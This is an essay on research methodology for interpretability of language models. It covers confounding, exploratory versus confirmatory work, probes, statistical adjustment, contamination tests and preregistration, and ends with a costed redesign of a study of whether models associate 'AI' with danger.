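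The analyst might try to strengthen the case by repeating the analysis with another ten threatening words. If the errors were independent, three positive results would raise the probability to 0.46. But if the frequency of "AI" produced the first result, it will probably produce the second too. Suppose that after one positive result, another follows 97 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 95 percent of the time if it is false. The second result then raises the probability only from 0.273 to 0.277.

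A second experiment is worth more if it provides a different kind of evidence from the first. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests asking how well one experiment's result predicts the next one's, because a less predictable result can add more. The analyst's cosines and probabilities do fairly well by this standard, since a hub among the embeddings can distort the cosines without changing the odds of "dangerous" over "safe". They still share some confounders, such as the way journalists write about AI in news articles.

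With these numbers, a negative result from the quick analysis is more informative than a positive one, because it lowers the probability that the hypothesis is true from 0.2 to 0.06. This makes the analysis useful as a filter. If 20 of 100 hypotheses were true, it would pass 66 and discard 34, including only two true ones, and the researcher would run about a third fewer controlled tests. The filter works less well if a confounder can also hide a real effect, for instance when the threatening words are much rarer than the household ones.

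### Exploratory and confirmatory research

*On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes exploratory research as a search for patterns that may suggest hypotheses. Confirmatory research tests hypotheses stated in advance, usually on new data and with a detailed plan. Exploration needs sensitivity to avoid missing what might be true, while confirmation also needs specificity to weed out false positives. The quick analysis above has a sensitivity of 90 percent but a specificity of 40 percent.

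Lange and colleagues stress that repeating an exploratory study does not make it confirmatory, because the two kinds of study need different designs. They also treat the distinction as a continuum, and a single study can contain both kinds of work. The imagined afternoon's analysis is close to the exploratory end. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends that a hypothesis be specific enough for a researcher to reject it definitively, and "the model associates AI with danger" is not that specific.

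Problems arise when researchers present exploratory results as confirmatory. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) argues that most empirical work in the field is presented this way. Researchers can do this without intending to deceive, since after finding a pattern they may sincerely remember having expected it.

Stating a prediction in advance helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. Nanda recalls working out which algorithm a small network should learn before seeing the main evidence, and feeling very confident when the evidence matched. Later work found that the network used a different algorithm, based on related mathematics.

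### The case for exploring

Analysts who write a full protocol before looking at any data will often test the wrong thing. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda separates an exploration stage, where the aim is to gain information, from a later stage of testing hypotheses. In Nanda's experience, junior researchers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis while they are still exploring. Exploration led Trabelsi and colleagues to a new question. Their preliminary results did not fit the expected link between AI and positive phrases, so they asked whether AI was close to every kind of phrase.

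Exploration also exposes bugs before much work depends on them. Devbunova found leaked answers by reading the rewritten prompts, and a quick look at the model's replies would show if it is answering the wrong question. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda recommends starting with fast experiments, even rough ones, and accepts holding a false belief for a while if the researcher keeps trying to refute it. A study of a single prompt is fine at this stage.

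In the same advice, Nanda says that researchers who are exploring should usually assign most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet", and that the main danger is becoming attached to one or two ideas. The seven rivals in the table are therefore a minimum. Nanda also often dismisses papers for not testing a simple, boring explanation, and estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough.

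*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses from its statistical framework. The exemption no longer applies once the analyst presents the result as a finding about what the model represents. Even a quick analysis has little reason to leave out every control. According to the same paper, several null models, such as shuffled labels, take no more compute than running the model once. The analyst could shuffle the embeddings and try the prompt "Cheese is" the same day.

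### A quick intervention

A quick analysis can include an intervention. The imagined analyst could replace "AI" with "electricity" in the prompt and find that the odds of "dangerous" over "safe" fall from 6 to 2. Unlike the cosines, this result would show that changing this word in this prompt changes the output. It would also show that the word "is" can't account for all of the original odds. But "AI" and "electricity" differ in novelty, topicality and spelling as well as in how dangerous people think they are, so the analyst still wouldn't know which difference changed the odds.

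The change may also be no larger than an unrelated edit would cause. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared the effects of targeted edits with those of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens. On MedPerturb, a medical dataset, the targeted edits had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of 120 tests. The method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a dataset of short biographies. Matching the size of the edit matters because models react more strongly when a larger share of the prompt changes. In the prompt "AI is", replacing "AI" changes half of the prompt if each word is one token.

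The analysis is also still exploratory after the intervention, because the analyst chose "electricity" that afternoon, perhaps after trying "cheese", and has no fresh prompts on which to test the result. Conversely, a confirmatory study can be purely observational. A team could fix its word lists in advance, measure the cosines in 50 new models and confirm that "AI" is closer to threatening words than other technologies are, without learning whether any model uses that closeness.

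### What the analyst may write

Nanda suggests matching the type of claim to the evidence, for example by claiming only that something happens in at least one case. An exploratory report on the imagined study could justifiably contain sentences like these:

- "In this model, the token embedding of 'AI' had an average cosine of 0.12 with these ten words and 0.07 with those ten."
- "We found at least one prompt, 'AI is', after which the model gave 'dangerous' a higher probability than 'safe'."
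- "Replacing 'AI' with 'electricity' in this prompt lowered the odds of 'dangerous' over 'safe' from 6 to 2."
- "We tried four prompts and chose the second word list after seeing the results for the first. All results are in the appendix."
- "Word frequency could also explain the difference in cosines. We have not tested this."
- "If the model represents AI as unusually dangerous, the odds should also be higher for 'AI' than for other new technologies of similar frequency, in prompts we have not yet run."

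The analysis does not support claims that the model "sees AI as a threat", that this makes it behave worse or that language models in general share the association. Reporting "p < 0.05" would not change that. Nanda distrusts exploratory results with p-values above 0.001, because a researcher might have tried so many hypotheses. Even a tiny p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation. If "AI" is a hub, its cosines really are higher, and measuring more words will lower the p-value without explaining why they are higher.

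## Designing a controlled follow-up study

In a controlled study, the hypothesis and each rival explanation predict different results, and the researcher decides how to interpret those results before seeing them.

### The order of decisions

A researcher starts by writing down the claim and the quantity that would test it, so that readers can tell which results would contradict the claim. For example, "The model represents sentiment," which names no quantity, could become "Turning a positive review into a negative one of the same length lowers the log-odds of 'good' over 'bad' by at least 0.5 on average."

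The researcher next lists rival explanations, because they determine what the study has to vary. Some can be manipulated directly. For example, writing long and short versions of both positive and negative reviews crosses length with sentiment, just as Devbunova crossed layout with context. If the reviews already exist, the researcher can match them instead, but matching discards data. Of the 1,000 film reviews in the first section, only 50 were positive and short and only 50 were negative and long, so four equal groups leave 200 reviews. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes another problem, for classifiers that predict people's strength from brain scans. Matching men and women on strength discards many of the strongest and weakest people, so the classifier learns from a narrower range. Matching can also inflate the classifier's measured accuracy, since Snoek and colleagues found that one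 common way of discarding cases tends to remove those that are hard to classify.

The researcher then collects many prompts, words and sources, uses some as development data to choose the layer, the token-pooling method and the exclusion rules, and keeps the rest for the final test. Splitting only the reviews is not enough, because a layer chosen with one framing may suit only that framing.

Each rival explanation needs its own null model, such as shuffled labels to check whether a flexible probe could produce the result, or a random network to check whether the raw input could. The researcher should run exactly the same program on the null data as on the real data, or a bias in the program may go unnoticed.

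The final test should include examples that reverse the suspected correlation, such as short praise and long complaints if praise is usually longer. A probe is worth using for an intervention only if it passes this test. The intervention needs its own controls, such as random changes of equal size.

A randomised intervention may still affect the outcome by a route other than the intended one. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* gives the example of a memory experiment that randomly varies how many items people have to remember and measures their reaction times. Randomisation shows that the number of items affects reaction time, but not that it does so through memory load and the time it takes to search memory. The imagined analyst's swap of "AI" for "electricity" has the same weakness.

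### Adjusting for what nobody can manipulate

Researchers cannot manipulate some nuisance variables. For example, they cannot make the populations of real places independent of their areas. In such cases, they can only adjust statistically, by estimating what the result would be if the nuisance variable did not vary.

One method is to regress the variable out of the activations. A linear regression predicts each activation h from the nuisance variable z, and the researcher keeps the remainder:

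h′ = h − (a + Bz)

Snoek and colleagues found that fitting this regression once on the whole dataset can push a classifier's accuracy significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression only on the training part of each split. Giving the nuisance variable to the classifier as an extra input doesn't control for it, because the classifier can use it to make its predictions.

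Partial correlation adjusts the result instead of the activations. If P is the probe's score, S the property and Z the nuisance variable, then

r(P, S | Z) = (r_PS − r_PZ r_SZ) / √((1 − r_PZ²)(1 − r_SZ²))

Suppose sentiment and length correlate at 0.8 in the film reviews. A noisy length detector might correlate at 0.9 with length and 0.72 with sentiment. Its partial correlation with sentiment, controlling for length, is 0, because 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. A probe that correlates at 0.9 with sentiment and 0.8 with length has a partial correlation of 0.26/0.36 = 0.72.

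Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, applied this to probes that read numerical facts about people and places. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the year a person's career began predicted birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. The researchers therefore calculated how well each probe tracked its own fact with the related fact held constant, and the reverse. These are the approximate levels they report for the same model:

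| Probe trained on | Own fact, related fact held constant | Related fact, own fact held constant |
|---|---|---|
| birth year | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| start of career | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| population | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| area | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The career probe seems to track mostly birth year, so intervening along its direction would probably also change the model's estimate of a person's age.

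### The encoding probe

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing by predicting the activations from several properties at once. They measure the error as the unexplained variance, 1 − R². To find what one group of features contributes beyond all the others, they leave it out, refit the regression and measure how much the error rises.

The two kinds of probe can lead to different conclusions. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. Yet removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs raised its error more than removing the speaker did. Speaker identity was easy to read from the activations but accounted for little of their variation. The model's last layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information only after the model was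 trained to recognise speakers.

In a study of BERT, Shen and colleagues compared grammatical features with fixed word vectors like those of Word2Vec. Leaving out either one raised the error, though leaving out the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that BERT represents some grammar that the words alone don't explain.

The method is still observational, so it can't show what the model uses. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the groups of features, because the size of a group's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it and how well. When two features overlap, leaving out just one gives neither credit for the information they share, so the researchers also left out pairs of groups together.

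### How adjustment goes wrong

Suppose a researcher adjusts for the number of words of praise in a review instead of its length. Suppose also that this number correlates at 0.8 with sentiment and 0.9 with the probe's score, and that the score correlates at 0.72 with sentiment. These are the same correlations as for the length detector, so the partial correlation is again 0. But here it would be wrong to conclude that the probe doesn't track sentiment. Reviewers use words of praise because they liked the film, and the model has to infer their sentiment from such words, so adjusting for them removes the evidence the model uses. Since the correlations are the same in both cases, the researcher has to use a causal diagram to decide which variables to adjust for.

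Adjusting for a variable that two properties both affect can also create a correlation between them. Suppose the length and sentiment of reviews are unrelated, but both affect how many readers mark a review as helpful, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of helpful votes. A detector that responds only to length has no correlation with sentiment, but adjusting for the number of votes gives it a partial correlation with sentiment of −0.36/0.64 = −0.56.

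Poor measurement causes a different error. Return to the noisy length detector, and suppose the researcher counts sentences instead of tokens, a measure that correlates at only 0.8 with true length. If the measurement error is random, the count correlates at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the probe and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with sentiment. The partial correlation is now

(0.72 − 0.72 × 0.64) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.64²)) = 0.49

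so a probe that detects only length appears to detect sentiment. Collecting more reviews makes this false result more significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the rate of false positives can approach 100 percent when samples are large and measurements only moderately reliable.

Both studies in the preceding sections are open to this objection. If the fixed word vectors miss part of what distinguishes one word from another, grammatical labels can supply some of that missing information and seem to contribute independently. If databases record the start of careers less accurately than births, the career probe would seem to be influenced by birth year even if it were not.

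Researchers sometimes decide not to adjust for a variable because it has no significant association with the outcome. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes several studies that reasoned this way. A real association can easily fail to reach significance in a small sample, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out confounding.

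### Excess separability

Researchers can test for benchmark contamination by training a probe to separate suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen in training, but the probe will also use any other difference between the two sets. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets out a protocol for this problem and reports where it failed.

The surface baseline is a classifier that uses the average token embedding, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and word probabilities from an independent model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set whose seen and unseen texts come from different periods, this classifier was about 86 percent accurate without using activations from later layers. Under the protocol, results on such data are inconclusive.

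The obvious definition of excess is the probe's accuracy at a layer minus the baseline's:

Δₗ = accuracyₗ − baseline

The highest Δ across layers turned out to be unusable as a test. In simulations without contamination, it gave false positives 3 percent of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99 percent of the time when it had 1,200. Adding features without adding data made the baseline classifier worse, which made the excess look larger.

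Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes with depth, using weights w that sum to zero across layers. Any constant baseline then cancels. The protocol also splits the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do. The model has seen neither group, so the accuracy of a probe that separates them shows what surface differences produce at each layer. The test statistic is

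T = Σ wₗ (accuracyₗ − placebo accuracyₗ)

For example, suppose the weights at three layers are −1, 0 and 1. If the accuracies are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66, the contrast is 0.06, and it stays the same if every accuracy shifts by the same amount. If the placebo accuracies are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, surface differences account for 0.04 of the contrast, and T, the remainder, is 0.02. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows how large T gets by chance. The probe reads the activation before the answer appears, because otherwise it might detect whether the model finds the question easy.

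In a model known to have seen part of a benchmark 7 or 50 times, one of four tests gave p = 0.0075, oddly at 7 repetitions rather than 50. Braun then repeated the random placebo split eight times per test and found that the placebo correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. Four other tests, on texts with well-matched surface features, were also negative.

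The study failed to detect contamination even where it existed. Models may still carry a trace of familiarity that a linear probe misses or that is too small to detect. Any control is an estimate, so the reported result should include the control's uncertainty.

### Controls in a study of social attribution

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models represent the factors that people consider when they assign blame, such as intention, foreknowledge and obligation. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are inside one of them, but the platoon leader does and chooses that one anyway. Separate questions ask how much responsibility or blame each person deserves.

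The researchers probed five open models for five factors and held out whole types of scenario, so a probe tested on military strikes had not been trained on any. In one of their three comparisons, they shuffled the labels, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent. In another, they compressed the activations to 64 random combinations, which generally lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues point out that the compressed activations still contain much of the information, so this comparison is not a chance baseline.

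The text-only baseline used short character sequences from the scenario text. The probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models, but less consistently in the two smaller ones. The baseline was also weak because its input included the scenario but not the question, so it made the same prediction for the general and the platoon leader, although only one of them knew about the workers. A fairer baseline would include the person's name and the sentences that contain it, or use embeddings from an unrelated model.

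Yu and colleagues also shifted activations along each factor's direction. Shifts along the intention and obligation directions moved the judgements as predicted in all five models, at 60 and 80 percent of the network's depth. They worked better than shifts of the same size along random directions or directions learned from shuffled labels, which is good evidence that the learned directions matter. But these directions may also represent something besides intention and obligation, because the researchers subtracted only their overlap with the other four factors, not with unlabelled factors such as how badly the person behaved overall.

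Their p-values also treat questions about the same scenario as independent. If a scenario has m questions whose results correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 550 of 1,000 shifts go in the predicted direction. If the shifts are independent, p is about 0.0008. But if each scenario has 12 questions and the shifts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 4.3 times larger and p rises to about 0.06. Resampling whole scenarios, as the researchers did for the models' accuracy, would avoid assuming that the shifts are independent.

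### Preregistration and sample size

A preregistration is a dated document in which researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers state the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because running another variant takes so little effort that it would otherwise go unreported.

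With open models, a researcher could secretly run the whole study before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher states in the registration which future models qualify and how to choose among them. A result that depends on one lucky combination of prompt and model will often fail on the next model.

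Preregistered tests need more possible outcomes than success and failure. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules models retain during training, marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, where unscoreable means that a check on the measurement itself failed. It also names results that would count as refutations. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory or pilot work, among other categories, and reports a gain of 6.4 points as unclear because its preset threshold was 8.25. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of automatic transcription, verified afterwards that its manipulation had taken place. This check is useful because a bug that leaves the activations unchanged would look just like a negative result.

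Researchers disagree about how well preregistration suits exploratory work. A reasonable compromise is to explore on development data and preregister only the final test.

To choose the sample size, the researcher writes the full analysis program and runs it on thousands of artificial datasets. Some contain the smallest effect worth detecting, and the share of these that produce significant results gives the power of the test. Others contain no effect, and the share of those that produce significant results gives the false-positive rate. Braun's simulations revealed three bad design choices. They did not reveal the unstable placebo because the simulated texts, unlike real ones, differed along a surface feature that the program could measure well. Simulated data therefore need realistic variation, preferably based on a pilot study.

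The reported uncertainty should cover everything the claim generalises over. If the claim is about prompts in general, the researcher resamples prompts as well as items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets a good example by stating that its intervals cover the choice of 17 vision models but not the choice of inputs, so readers know that other inputs might change the result by more than the intervals suggest.

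### Stating causal assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that even a well-executed intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim;
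- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

None of the ten papers they examined had such a section, although six discussed some assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the full papers contain.

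Perhaps the most serious objection is that the new sections would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from empty ones. That may be hard, since the two coders in the larger audit agreed only weakly on whether an abstract disclosed assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Stock phrases would be harder to use if papers had to name a result that would refute the assumption.

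### The AI-and-danger study, redesigned

The new hypothesis is that naming AI rather than another technology at least doubles the odds of danger words over safety words, because the model represents AI as dangerous. The numbers below are proposed values rather than results.

The study compares AI with 39 other technologies that have both a short and a long name, such as VR and virtual reality. Crossing the 40 technologies with two forms of the name and two kinds of text, news and everyday conversation, gives 160 cells. People who have not seen the pilot results write 20 framings for each kind of text, such as "The report described {name} as" for news and "My neighbour thinks {name} is" for everyday conversation. Each of the 80 names appears in all 40 framings, which makes 3,200 prompts.

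For each prompt, the researcher averages the log-odds over ten word pairs of similar frequency, such as "dangerous" and "safe". The main measure is AI's average minus the average for the other 39 technologies. This double contrast removes any general preference for "dangerous" after "is". The same runs also give the odds of "powerful" over "weak" and "controversial" over "accepted". As a check, the measure must rank nerve gas and landmines above pillows and spoons, or the result can't be scored.

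**Number of framings.** Let F be the variance of AI's lead across framings, T the variance between the other technologies and R the remaining variance. With k framings and m other technologies,

standard error = √(F/k + T/m + R/(km))

Suppose that F = 1, T = 0.5 and R = 2. A doubling of the odds is 0.69 in log-odds, so at the 5 percent level the power is:

| Framings | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|
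| 1 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 94% |

The pilot would replace these guesses with estimates, and a simulation would replace the formula.

People write about AI more than about almost any other technology, so choosing different comparison technologies can't fully control for name frequency. As a secondary analysis, the researcher can regress the log-odds on name frequency among the other 39 technologies. However, AI's name frequency is near or beyond the end of their range, so the adjusted result is partly extrapolation. Adjusting for how often news articles call each technology dangerous would be a mistake, because the model probably learned the association partly from such articles.

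The intervention changes activations along a danger direction, which is the difference in mean activation between the dangerous and safe sentences in 200 matched pairs. The pairs don't mention technology and cover subjects such as thin and thick ice. The researcher tests the direction on cases that reverse the usual link between danger and unpleasantness, such as ugly but harmless spiders and sweet-smelling poisons. At a middle layer chosen in the pilot, the researcher sets the activation of AI's name to the other technologies' average along this direction and measures how much AI's lead shrinks. The reverse intervention sets the other technologies' activations to AI's value along the same direction. As controls, the researcher makes changes of the same size along 99 random directions and along directions for power and controversy. The main causal assumption is that the edit changes the model's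 representation of danger and nothing else that affects the danger words. This assumption would be in doubt if the edit shifted the odds of "powerful" over "weak" as much as it shifted the odds of the danger words.

The rivals make different predictions:

| Rival explanation | It predicts | The hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" resembles other capitalised abbreviations | a lead for "AI" but not for "artificial intelligence" | a lead for both |
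| the model imitates news reports | a lead only in news framings | a lead in both kinds of text |
| the model represents AI as powerful or controversial | those word pairs shift at least as much | the danger pairs shift more |
| AI's activation is extreme in many directions | high scores on unrelated directions too | a high score mainly for danger |
| the analyst chose favourable prompts | no lead in the new framings | a lead in the new framings |
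| any large edit disrupts the model | random directions shrink the lead as much | the danger direction shrinks it more |

The hypothesis fails if the 95 percent interval for AI's lead, resampled over framings and technologies, lies entirely below a doubling of the odds. It also fails if the odds of "powerful" or "controversial" rise as much as those of the danger words. If AI has the predicted lead but the intervention removes less than half of it, or no more than interventions along random directions do, the study supports an association but not the proposed cause. About half of all technologies will be above average, so the researcher should call AI *unusually* dangerous in the model's representation only if it ranks first or second of 40, as a randomly chosen member of the group would 5 percent of the time.

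A model's next-word probabilities can differ from what it writes, so the researcher also collects short passages. Under each framing, the model writes five passages for each of six technologies (AI and five of the others), then five more for AI after the intervention. This adds 1,400 passages per model. Judges check the passages for warnings of harm, with the technology's name blanked out.

**Cost.** One run means processing one short prompt once.

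| Part of the study | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| main prompts | 3,200 |
| nerve gas, landmines, pillows and spoons | 160 |
| sentences for three concept directions and the reversed test | 1,400 |
| AI prompts: 80 × 102 directions × 3 strengths | 24,480 |
| reverse intervention: 78 names × 40 framings | 3,120 |
| unrelated grammar and arithmetic, with and without the edit | 400 |
| total | 32,760 |

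The study would need about 197,000 runs across five existing open models and a sixth released after registration. A pilot on the first five, with 200 other prompts and eight candidate layers, would add 9,000 runs. For models with 8 billion parameters and prompts of 30 tokens, the runs and the written passages would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations. This would take about an hour at the speed Braun assumes for a consumer graphics card, though loading models and generating text would extend this to perhaps a day. Writing the framings, choosing the technologies and checking the sentence pairs would take several weeks.
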